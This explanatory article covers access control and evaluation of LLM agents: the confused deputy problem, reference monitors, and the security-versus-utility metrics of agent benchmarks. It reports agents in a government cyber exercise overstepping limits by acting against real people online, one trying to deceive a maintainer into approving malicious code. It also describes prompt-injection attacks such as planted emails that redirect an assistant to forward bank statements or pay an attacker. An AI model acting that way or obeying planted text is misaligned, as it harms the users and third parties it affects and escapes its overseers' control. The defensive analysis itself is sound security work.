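# Access control and auditing of LLM agents' actions, and what they cost in completed tasks

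## What operating-system security offers to AI agents

An LLM agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. These tools let it read files, run commands, send email and use online services, usually with the full authority of the person it works for. Access control means deciding which of these actions to allow, and auditing means keeping a record of them to check later. Operating-system designers developed both from the 1960s onwards, when many people began to share one computer and needed protection from each other's programs. Researchers and software companies now apply the same ideas to agents.

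Defences that restrict an agent's actions also prevent it from completing some tasks. For example, blocking an assistant from sending email stops it from leaking information by email, but also from confirming a dentist's appointment that way. Studies of these defences therefore usually report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that reach their goal, and task utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

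Permissions matter even when nobody is attacking the agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times, with agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

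No agent broke out of its sandbox, the environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. AISI had deliberately opened internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this a failure of authority rather than containment, because the agents could do more than anyone intended. AISI's remedies fit that reading. It is adding finer controls on network access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, because its general security monitoring detected the activity only afterwards.

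The figure of 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went outside it.

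### The agent loop

An assistant might have three tools, one to search the user's mail, one to add events to a calendar and one to send mail. The user types, "Put the appointments from this week's email in my calendar." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow, which are much the same in most agents.

The model runs inside ordinary software called the harness. The harness starts a list of messages containing its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any saved notes about the user, and the request, and sends the list to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, requesting a mail search. The harness parses the call, runs the search with the user's credentials, and adds the emails it finds to the list. It then sends the longer list to the model, which returns a call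 to create an event on Thursday at three. The harness creates the event and adds the confirmation to the list. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or a fixed number of steps is reached.

The model only produces text. The harness carries out every action on the calendar or mailbox, so it is a natural place for a check. The list of messages is more troublesome because, by the second round, it holds the user's request and the text of a dozen emails, many from people the user has never met, and the model works from all of it at once.

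### The confused deputy

If one of those emails contains text telling the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address, the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in data the agent will read so that the agent acts for them instead of its user. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) class it with a familiar kind of attack on ordinary software, in which untrusted input takes control of what a program does next.

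Every conventional check passes, because the user has logged in, the assistant has permission to read and send mail, and the mail server receives a valid request. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it holds authority from one party and another party gets it to use that authority for them.

The name comes from an incident that Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission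 to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for which file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. Patching the rules caused further problems. New clauses that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Anyone who writes rules for an agent's tool calls faces the same two risks, creating security holes and blocking legitimate actions.

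His remedy was the capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. With capabilities, the compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a ticket for it.

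The mail assistant's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so once they could specify whose authority each request used, they could get it right every time. A language model has no equivalent lines of code, and when it produces a call to forward an email, nothing in the call reliably shows whether it came from the user's instructions or the attacker's. Capabilities still help, since an assistant without a capability for sending mail cannot forward anything. But if the user has asked it to answer a message, it needs the same permission that the attacker wants to exploit.

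### Who may do what

A US Air Force panel strongly influenced the vocabulary for such permissions. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, so it convened the panel, whose conclusions are reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). A subject is anything that can use the system's resources, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can use: data, a device, or another program. The permissions form a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in each cell. For the calendar task, the assistant's row might hold "read" under the inbox, "read" and "add" under the calendar, and nothing under outgoing mail. A system can store the matrix by columns, as a list on each object of who may use it (an access control list), or by rows, as the set of capabilities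 that each subject holds.

Systems differ in who sets permissions and on what grounds. Under discretionary access control, the creator of an object can change who has access to it. Most personal computers work this way, which offers little protection against a misled agent because a program running as the user can share or delete whatever the user can. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that owners cannot waive. Military classification is the standard example. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a system called ADEPT that tracked the classification of everything a program read and automatically gave its output the highest classification it had read. This was an early form of information-flow control, in which the labels on data also apply to anything a program derives from it.

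The 1975 paper contains examples of both role-based and attribute-based access control, though the terms came later. In role-based control, permission depends on the job. An airline's reservation agent, for example, may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on his flights. In attribute-based control, permission depends on facts about the request, as when a file's owner lets others open it only on weekdays between nine and four.

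Roles suit people whose duties rarely change. An AI assistant may sort receipts and then book flights five minutes later, and a role that covers both tasks grants more access than either one needs. Bhushan therefore wants each access decision to consider the current task and the chain of delegation behind it, as well as the identities involved. This is attribute-based access control with attributes that are demanding to supply, since somebody has to provide a trustworthy description of the task.

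The same difficulty affects least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the permissions its job requires. In the easy cases that Pirch and colleagues give, a weather add-on does not need private email, and a spreadsheet add-on does not need an unrestricted command line. It is harder to decide what a whole task requires. A compiler's needs hardly change from one run to the next, whereas the calendar assistant may discover halfway through that an appointment is in an attachment or on a web page. The task fails if the assistant has too few permissions, but permissions broad enough for every contingency restrict it very little.

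### The reference monitor

The Air Force panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. A barrier around the machine does nothing against such a person, so the defence has to sit inside, at the point where programs reach for data. Anderson called the idea a reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements for it:

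- It must be "tamper proof". If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
- It must "always be invoked". Any program that can skip the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and those tests must be complete. Otherwise no one can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but not while the supervisor program was working on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it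 several times.

Two of Anderson's warnings apply to agents with little change. He thought there was little chance of securing a system by retrofit. Li and colleagues observe that agents acquired most of the functions of an operating system within about three years, while the matching protections came later and only in part, often as advice to the model where an operating system would enforce a rule. Anderson also had little confidence in break-in tests, and the same caution applies to a low attack success rate for an agent. The result depends on the testers' skill, and if they fail to break in, the state of the system's security is still unknown.

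The reference monitor also assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times. An agent meets this assumption only formally, because the login identifies the user the agent works for but not who wrote the text that led to a particular tool call.

Saltzer and Schroeder included the monitor's requirements in a wider set of eight design principles. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look.

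| Principle | What it asks of a design |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep it small and simple enough to inspect line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object |
| Open design | Do not depend on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys instead of one |
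| Least privilege | Give each program and user only what the job needs |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly |

Fail-safe defaults, which refuse any action not explicitly permitted, directly affect how much work an agent completes. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred them because their mistakes are easier to notice. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused will complain, and someone will correct the list of permitted actions, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Refusal is therefore the better default for security, but a strict policy's early mistakes will block legitimate work, and when an agent works unattended, there may be nobody present to report them.

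Psychological acceptability is the most important of these requirements for designers of agents. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted interfaces so easy that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly", and they expected errors wherever people had to translate what they wanted protected into an unfamiliar specification language. Someone who gives an agent a task in one sentence is unlikely to write a permission matrix for it. The agent could instead ask for approval before each action, but Pirch and colleagues expect users to tire of the prompts and grant more than they should, as happened with mobile phones.

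An operating system adds a sandbox and an audit trail to the monitor. A sandbox restricts a program's view of the machine, so the program cannot reach most of what it might damage. For an agent, this could mean one working folder, a short list of network addresses and no stored passwords. Any openings left in the sandbox limit the protection it gives, as the AISI incident showed. The audit trail records which subject did what to which object, and whether the monitor allowed it. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable records of a breach could replace elaborate prevention, but noted that few computer systems relied on this because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it. An audit trail therefore needs protection from the program it describes.

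### How far the comparison goes

Pirch and colleagues draw the comparison between agents and operating systems part by part. What they call the agent runtime is the harness.

| In an agent | In an operating system | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Harness | Kernel (the privileged core) | Mediator of access |
| Tools | System calls (requests to the kernel) | Interface to functions |
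| Skills (add-on instructions and tools) | Programs | Executable unit |
| Model's context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Storage | Persistent storage |
| Gateway for messages | Network | Communication |
| Timed triggers | Scheduler | Planning of execution |

An operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a fraudulent email or installs something harmful. Pirch and colleagues hold an agent's harness to the same standard. It should enforce its rules on which actions to allow, refuse or send for approval, whatever the model produces. They see no near prospect of a model that resists manipulation, so they want the guarantee to come from outside the model. The four deployed assistants they tested fell short of this standard, and each gave way to at least one serious attack.

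The comparison is weakest for memory. Operating systems can mark a region of memory as data, which the processor will then refuse to execute, but nothing in a model's context can be marked this way. The user's request and a stranger's email both appear there as natural language, and current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Pirch and colleagues regard defences that try to teach models this distinction or filter for it as useful, but not as an enforceable boundary. They recommend labelling untrusted data with its origin and checking tool calls outside the model.

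Tools also lack the isolation that programs have. When programs are chained together on an ordinary computer, each has its own memory and receives only what the previous one passes on. In an agent, every tool's output goes into a shared context, so the text of one email can influence a calendar entry or a payment three steps later. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt to prevent this in the assistants they studied. They think it is feasible to give each tool call its own context with only the data it needs.

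Another mismatch is that operating systems mainly protect users from one another, while an agent normally runs under its user's own account. When the agent deletes the wrong folder or forwards the wrong email, the operating system treats the action as the user's own. Li and colleagues centre their account on this problem. Their title refers to ring 0, the processor mode in which an operating system's core runs without restriction. They argue that an agent's output has, by default, comparable freedom over everything the user owns.

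They also map agents onto operating systems differently, treating the model and its context as the processor and the whole agent as the operating system. Working from standard textbooks, they listed 116 operating-system mechanisms and looked for each of them in agents. Only 11 had a full equivalent and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Pirch and colleagues start from the parts an agent has and ask how to harden them, while a textbook list also reveals protections that no part of the agent provides. Both approaches treat the model as something to constrain and place the check outside it. Neither provides a way to check whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

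## How attack success and task utility are measured

Researchers who build a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing and comparing systems, write both the user's request and the attacker's goal, so they know whether the user or the attacker wanted an email sent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a benchmark for agents that call tools, and *AgentDyn* (2026) lists it among the three most widely used in agent security.

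### A run of AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates four environments, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals. Each set is known as a suite. The first version had these:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Obtain a security code from the user's mail |
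| Slack (workplace messaging) | 11 | 21 | 5 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill stored in a file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which gives 629 pairs from 97 user tasks. The workspace suite later grew to 14 attacker goals, so version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, as *SecOPD* (2026) reports.

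Suppose the user wants the bill paid and the attacker wants the money. A run on this pair has four steps:

1. The benchmark loads the banking suite's starting state, a set of invented accounts, transactions and files. Some fields are placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written something, and the benchmark fills them with text that promotes the attacker's goal.
2. The agent receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and runs its usual loop. The tools read and change only the simulated state, so no real money moves.
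3. When the agent stops, a program called the utility function examines its final answer and the state before and after the run. It returns true if the agent has done the user's task and false if not.
4. A second program, the security function, tests whether the attacker's goal has come about.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a check for every task, although having another language model grade the runs would have been less work. They decided against a model grader because text that misleads the agent might also mislead the grader.

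Fixed programs are harder to fool, but they can be too rigid. In one Slack task described in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The utility function tests whether the colleague's inbox holds exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails. The same paper reports cases in which the planted text overwrites material that the task needs, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker.

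Most of the tasks are short. Some need as many as 18 tool calls, but the average is three, according to *AgentDyn*, which introduces a benchmark of longer tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that in most existing benchmarks the user's request specifies the whole task, which favours defences that keep the agent from acting on what it reads.

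### Four fractions

Debenedetti and colleagues report the first three of the fractions below. Studies of access control often report the fourth as well.

| Measure | What researchers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | User tasks that the agent solves with no attack present | All user tasks |
| Utility under attack | Pairs in which the agent solves the user's task despite the planted text | All pairs |
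| Targeted attack success rate | Pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal | All pairs |
| False denial rate | Legitimate actions, or tasks, that the check refuses | All legitimate actions, or tasks |

For example, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, AISI's version of the benchmark, quotes a result from the original leaderboard for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With no attack present, the agent solved 69.1% of the user tasks (67 of 97). With an attack present, it solved the user's task in 50.1% of pairs (315 of 629) and achieved the attacker's goal in 47.7% (300 of 629). When Inspect Evals ran the same model against the same kind of attack in its own harness, the attack success rate was only 31.4%, so the rate depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

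The 315 and the 300 may overlap, because an agent can pay the bill and also send money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as solving the task "without any adversarial side effects", but the benchmark runs its two checks separately, and *SecOPD* notes that both measures can be met in the same run. The totals therefore don't show how many of the 315 users also lost money.

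The drop from benign utility to utility under attack measures a harm that the attack success rate does not. Some attackers only want to stop the agent from working, and planted text can also keep an agent from finishing the user's task without getting it to do what the attacker wanted. A defence that ends the run when it detects planted text will have a low attack success rate, but it will also leave the user's task, such as paying a bill, unfinished.

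Benign utility can be calculated as a share of user tasks or as a share of pairs, each of which combines a user task with an attacker goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) measured it by removing the planted text and running the same schedule of pairs, so the agent may repeat a user task once for each attacker goal. In version 1.2.1, the workspace suite supplies 41% of the user tasks but 59% of the pairs, so an agent that is better at office work than at banking will score higher when utility is calculated over pairs.

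### What counts as a successful attack

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviewed 86 papers and found that 66 gave attack success or an equivalent as their main result. But the papers measured it at different points. Some counted an attack as successful once a malicious record entered the agent's memory, even if the agent never acted on it, while others required the attacker's goal to be complete.

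Even within AgentDojo, the security function and a record of executed tool calls can give different results. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that checks each tool call against a written policy. With the gate in place and a Llama model running the Slack tasks, AgentDojo's attack success rate was 10.5%, but none of the attacks it counted as successful had led to a malicious tool call that changed anything. Such differences have two causes. Some attacker goals require only that the agent say something, such as recommending a particular hotel, so a gate on tool calls cannot block them. Also, some security functions examine all the calls that the agent attempted, including those that the gate stopped.

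The security function also made the opposite error in nine workspace pairs, where it did not register that the agent had deleted items on the attacker's orders. For access control, a count of the harmful actions that ran is more informative, but researchers have to collect it themselves.

### What counts as a false denial

Benign utility falls both when the access check refuses a call that a legitimate task needs and when the model misunderstands the request. *AgentGuardian* (2026) separates these failures by reporting one rate for legitimate inputs that the access rules wrongly block and another for inputs that the rules allow but the model mishandles. The first is a false denial rate. Without it, someone who sees 70% benign utility cannot tell whether to loosen the policy or find a better model.

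Researchers also have to decide whether to count calls or tasks, because one task can include several refused calls, and a refused call does not always mean the task failed. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment authorisation, one level had a policy that refused every transfer. Models often tried again after a refusal, and there were 9,385 refused calls in 4,960 runs. At three less strict levels, 172 runs contained a refusal, but 15 of those also contained a successful payment.

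Even a low rate of wrongly refused calls can block many tasks. If a check wrongly refused 2% of legitimate calls at random, about 18% of tasks that needed ten calls would have at least one call refused.

Measuring a false denial rate also requires legitimate requests. Every request in *APort Vault* came from an attack, so although the policy allowed 99.27% of calls at the three less strict levels, this figure does not measure how often it would obstruct an honest user. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested both kinds of request on a system that combines a policy gate with a sandbox. Attack success fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7%, while the system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks (6 of 54). With so few tasks, a single case moves the refusal rate by almost two percentage points. The rate was 20.4% (11 of 54) before Jing reviewed the cases one by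 one.

Jing also had a language model judge actions on its own. The model held up only 1 of 30 legitimate tasks, but it let through 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. The two tests used different samples, so Jing takes the comparison to show only the direction of the difference, not its size. A false denial rate depends on which legitimate tasks researchers include, and a sample with few unusual requests will make any policy look less restrictive.

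### Agent Security Bench and WASP

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of attack than AgentDojo but uses simpler tasks. It has ten scenarios, including IT management and investment, with 50 user tasks and 400 attack tools. The attacks arrive through the user's prompt, the agent's memory, its standing instructions and the data it reads. A user task counts as complete if the agent uses all the required tools, and an attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tools. AgentDojo's functions instead check the state that the tools leave behind.

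ASB's best-known result, an average attack success rate of 84.3%, comes from combining several kinds of attack. Indirect prompt injection alone succeeded 27.6% of the time, averaged over the same 13 models. The 27.6% figure is more comparable with AgentDojo's results, though the tasks still differ, since *AgentDyn* classes ASB's as single-step.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a web browser. The agents work on private copies of GitLab, where programmers collaborate on code, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker can post on these sites as any member could but cannot alter the rest of the page. There are 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or taking over an account. Each goal appears with two user tasks and two forms of attack, which makes 84 cases.

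WASP measures two attack success rates. The intermediate rate counts cases in which the agent leaves the user's task to pursue the attacker's, as judged by a language model. The end-to-end rate counts cases in which the attacker's goal is complete, according to a program that checks the final state of the site. Across the agents tested, the intermediate rate ranged from about 17% to 86%, but the end-to-end rate never exceeded 17%. Many agents started the attacker's task but then clicked on the wrong things, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures. A more capable agent would presumably complete more of the attacks it starts, so low end-to-end rates for early browser agents are weak evidence about later ones.

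WASP's user tasks are deliberately easy, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 82% of them while under attack, but only 19% of a more ordinary set of tasks on the same two sites. Researchers can instead measure utility on a different benchmark. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports an attack success rate of zero on WASP for an agent called Baya, and a utility of 77.8% on WebArena Verified, a set of hand-checked web tasks. This utility figure is more realistic than WASP's own, but it comes from different tasks than the attack success rate, and only the WASP runs included attacks.

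### Why neither figure is enough alone

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero. Evtimov and colleagues measure utility under attack because an agent could otherwise achieve perfect security by stopping at once. In practice, the measured utility of an agent that does nothing may be above zero, because a check that looks for unwanted changes can pass an agent that has changed nothing. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) therefore includes a test for AgentDojo tasks that succeed when the agent does nothing. Conversely, an agent that runs any tool call the model produces can have high utility but no protection.

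Weak models, like agents that refuse, can look secure when only attack success is measured. In ASB, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate of the 13 models, at 19.0%, but completed none of the user tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them, but 56.4% of attacks on it succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two figures in a score called net resilient performance:

net resilient performance = utility with no attack × (1 − attack success rate)

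Mixtral scores 0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.6%, so a model doesn't score well just by being safe if it is also useless. But two agents with the same score can differ in ways that matter to users. An agent that completes every task and falls for half of all attacks scores 50%, and so does one that completes half its tasks and falls for none. A bank would prefer the agent that resists every attack, while someone sorting holiday photographs would prefer the one that completes every task.

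Debenedetti and colleagues plot attack success against benign utility and highlight the defences that no other defence beats on both measures. In their tests on GPT-4o, several defences raised benign utility, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions. A detector that scanned tool results for planted text lowered benign utility because it produced many false alarms.

The plot also depends on the choice of tasks. One of the more effective defences had the model select the tools it would need before reading any untrusted data, and it cut attack success to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the user tasks only read data, while the attacker's goal required the agent to send or change something. In 17% of the pairs of user task and attack, the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack, so the defence offered no protection. The same defence would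 have looked worse on a benchmark with more requests to answer emails and fewer to summarise them.

### Counting the approvals

All these measures leave out the user's time. Many commercial agents ask for approval before they do anything consequential. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read files in one popular editor without the user's approval but needs it for other tool calls. Two agents may therefore score the same on task completion and security even if one interrupts its user five times as often.

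Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures, which they apply to agents with information-flow control. A tool call that complies with the policy runs at once, and any other call goes to a person for approval. Let *n* be the number of tasks and *v* the number of non-compliant calls in a run, which is also the number of approvals the run needs. HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate".

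HITL load = the sum of *v* over all tasks that the agent completes

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*) ÷ *n*

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no approvals. TCR@∞ is the share it completes when any number of approvals is allowed, which corresponds to the completion rate AgentDojo normally reports.

An invented example with ten tasks shows how the measures behave:

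| Number of tasks | Outcome | Approvals per task | Contribution to HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completed | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Completed | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Completed | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Failed | Not counted | 0 |

Five of the ten tasks need no approval, so TCR@0 is 50%. Allowing one approval per task adds two more, so TCR@1 is 70%. Allowing two adds another, so TCR@2 is 80%. Further approvals don't raise the rate, because the agent fails the other two tasks regardless. The HITL load is 4.

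Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the load because, in most of their failed runs, the agent kept attempting forbidden actions without making progress, and a person would soon have stopped it. But if the agent in the example failed the task that needs two approvals, its load would fall from 4 to 2, so a lower load is an improvement only if TCR@∞ has not dropped as well.

### Unequal baselines

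Kolluri and colleagues use these measures to criticise earlier evaluations of defences that enforce fixed rules, including information-flow control. Those evaluations reported reductions in task completion of up to 30% on AgentDojo. The defended agent was given no approvals, so any call that broke the policy counted against it, and its score is a TCR@0. It was compared with an undefended agent that could take any action. In a product that asks before consequential actions, the undefended agent would need a person to approve however many such calls it made, so its score is a TCR@∞. The difference between the two scores therefore includes the effect of unlimited human approvals, and overstates how much the defence reduces task completion.

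Suppose the agent in the invented example is the defended one, and an undefended agent also completes eight of the ten tasks. The usual comparison is 50% against 80%, a loss of 30 percentage points. But if the undefended agent has to ask for approval before every consequential action, and only three of its eight completed tasks involve no such action, its TCR@0 is 30%. The defended agent is then 20 points ahead when nobody is available to approve anything, and the two are level with unlimited approvals. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues, agents with information-flow control also completed more tasks unaided than an agent that had to ask every time.

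The criticism is fair for products that ask for approval by default, but how much it matters depends on whether users leave the prompts on. A user who has turned them off gets eight tasks done without interruption, and would notice the loss on moving to an agent that completes five. That user also accepts the undefended agent's attack success rate. For them, the earlier comparison describes the choice correctly, provided that it reports both the number of tasks completed and the attack success rate.

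Both new measures assume that people approve correctly, but no one actually approved calls in the experiments. Kolluri and colleagues ran the agents on AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, counted the calls that failed the policy, and assumed that a person would approve each of these calls if the run completed its task. For runs under attack, they assumed that a person would recognise and stop malicious calls. They acknowledge, as Pirch and colleagues do, that people tire of frequent requests for approval.

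If a tired user approves an attacker's payment, the attack succeeds, but neither formula accounts for it. If a cautious user refuses a legitimate call, the real completion rate is lower than TCR@*k* suggests. TCR@0 is the most reliable of these figures because it involves no approvals, though it still depends on correct labels and a correct policy. It also covers only security. An agent that misreads its instructions and deletes the wrong folder may comply with the policy at every step, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control cannot replace human approval as a guard against such mistakes.

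## Where a check has to sit to be enforced

A programmer who wants a coding agent to write files only inside one project folder can put that rule in three places. She can write it in the prompt and rely on the model to obey. She can program the harness to refuse any tool call whose path is outside the folder. Or she can run the agent in a sandbox, so that the operating system blocks writes outside the folder, whichever program attempts them. The choice matters only when the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

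Li and colleagues judged eleven kinds of defence by Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor: nothing can skip the check, the program it governs cannot alter it, and someone can verify it. These are their verdicts on the main ones:

| Defence | Place | Always invoked | Tamper proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the standing instructions | Prompt | No | No | No |
| Markers around untrusted text | Prompt | No | No | No |
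| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Model | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks (code that runs before each tool call) | Harness | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control | Harness | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Harness | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a formal policy language | Harness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | Operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

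A rule in the prompt meets none of the three criteria. The model may not follow it, the untrusted text that the rule is supposed to govern is in the same input and can override it, and nobody can check in advance how the model will behave. Checks outside the model can meet the first two criteria, but only for the actions that pass through them.

The full marks for sandboxes are generous on the third criterion, for which Li and colleagues ask whether someone can check the policy beforehand. A list of permitted folders is easy to check, but Anderson also wanted the enforcing code to be small enough to test completely. A modern operating-system kernel is far larger than the one he thought too big to verify. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a flaw in the software beneath many agent sandboxes that let a confined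 program reach the host's files. The software's developers have since patched the flaw.

### Rules in the prompt

Prompt rules reduce forbidden actions. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured the reduction using a registry of 507 tools for payments, messaging, software development and similar work. Each agent's role entitled it to one group of tools. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool belonged to a group the agent was not allowed to use, and some requests falsely claimed the authority to override the rules. The model chose from 71 to 182 tools at a time.

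Each model did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it had no guidance. In the second, the prompt named every permitted tool and prohibited the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool servers) removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model called a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
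|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design. A model cannot choose a tool it has never been shown unless planted text supplies the tool's name, and in that case the proxy checks the agent's role again when the call arrives and refuses it. This holds as long as the tools are labelled correctly and nobody can forge an agent's identity. It also holds only between groups of tools, so an agent entitled to use payment tools can still pay the wrong person.

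The figures for prompt rules are less reliable. Uppala's test forced the model to call some tool on every task, so it could not decline. In a separate test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and allowed them to make no call. With the rule in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, which suggests that the forced choice accounts for much of its 11.5% in the first test. Qwen made no call in 35% and Llama in 13%. All three models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and Uppala tried only one wording of the rule, so the range of 4% to 37% is a poor estimate for current models. It is better evidence that compliance is hard to predict, since an operator could not have known in advance which of Llama and Qwen would respect the list.

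Uppala also measured what the proxy did to legitimate work, with 140 requests that the agent's permitted tools could satisfy. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, but the models' success rates still changed:

| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

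Uppala says the shorter list of tools caused the differences and warns against attributing them to the proxy itself. The Qwen agent would still complete about 17 fewer of the 140 tasks if it were moved from prompt rules to the proxy. A false denial rate would not include this loss, because the check never refused anything.

Jing tested prompt rules on three newer models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told each model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and the model then ruled on 150 proposed actions, five times each. Together, the three models let the action proceed in 78.1% of their rulings on dangerous actions.

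That rate needs careful interpretation because Jing counts a request for approval as permission, reasoning that an agent working alone or under an attacker's control would approve its own request. But the prompt had told the models to ask, so in some of the counted failures the model did as instructed. The same test also found inconsistency that does not depend on how these requests are counted. Even at the setting that makes output least random, a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. An access rule that gives different answers to the same question is hard to rely on, even if most of the answers are right.

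### One tool at a time

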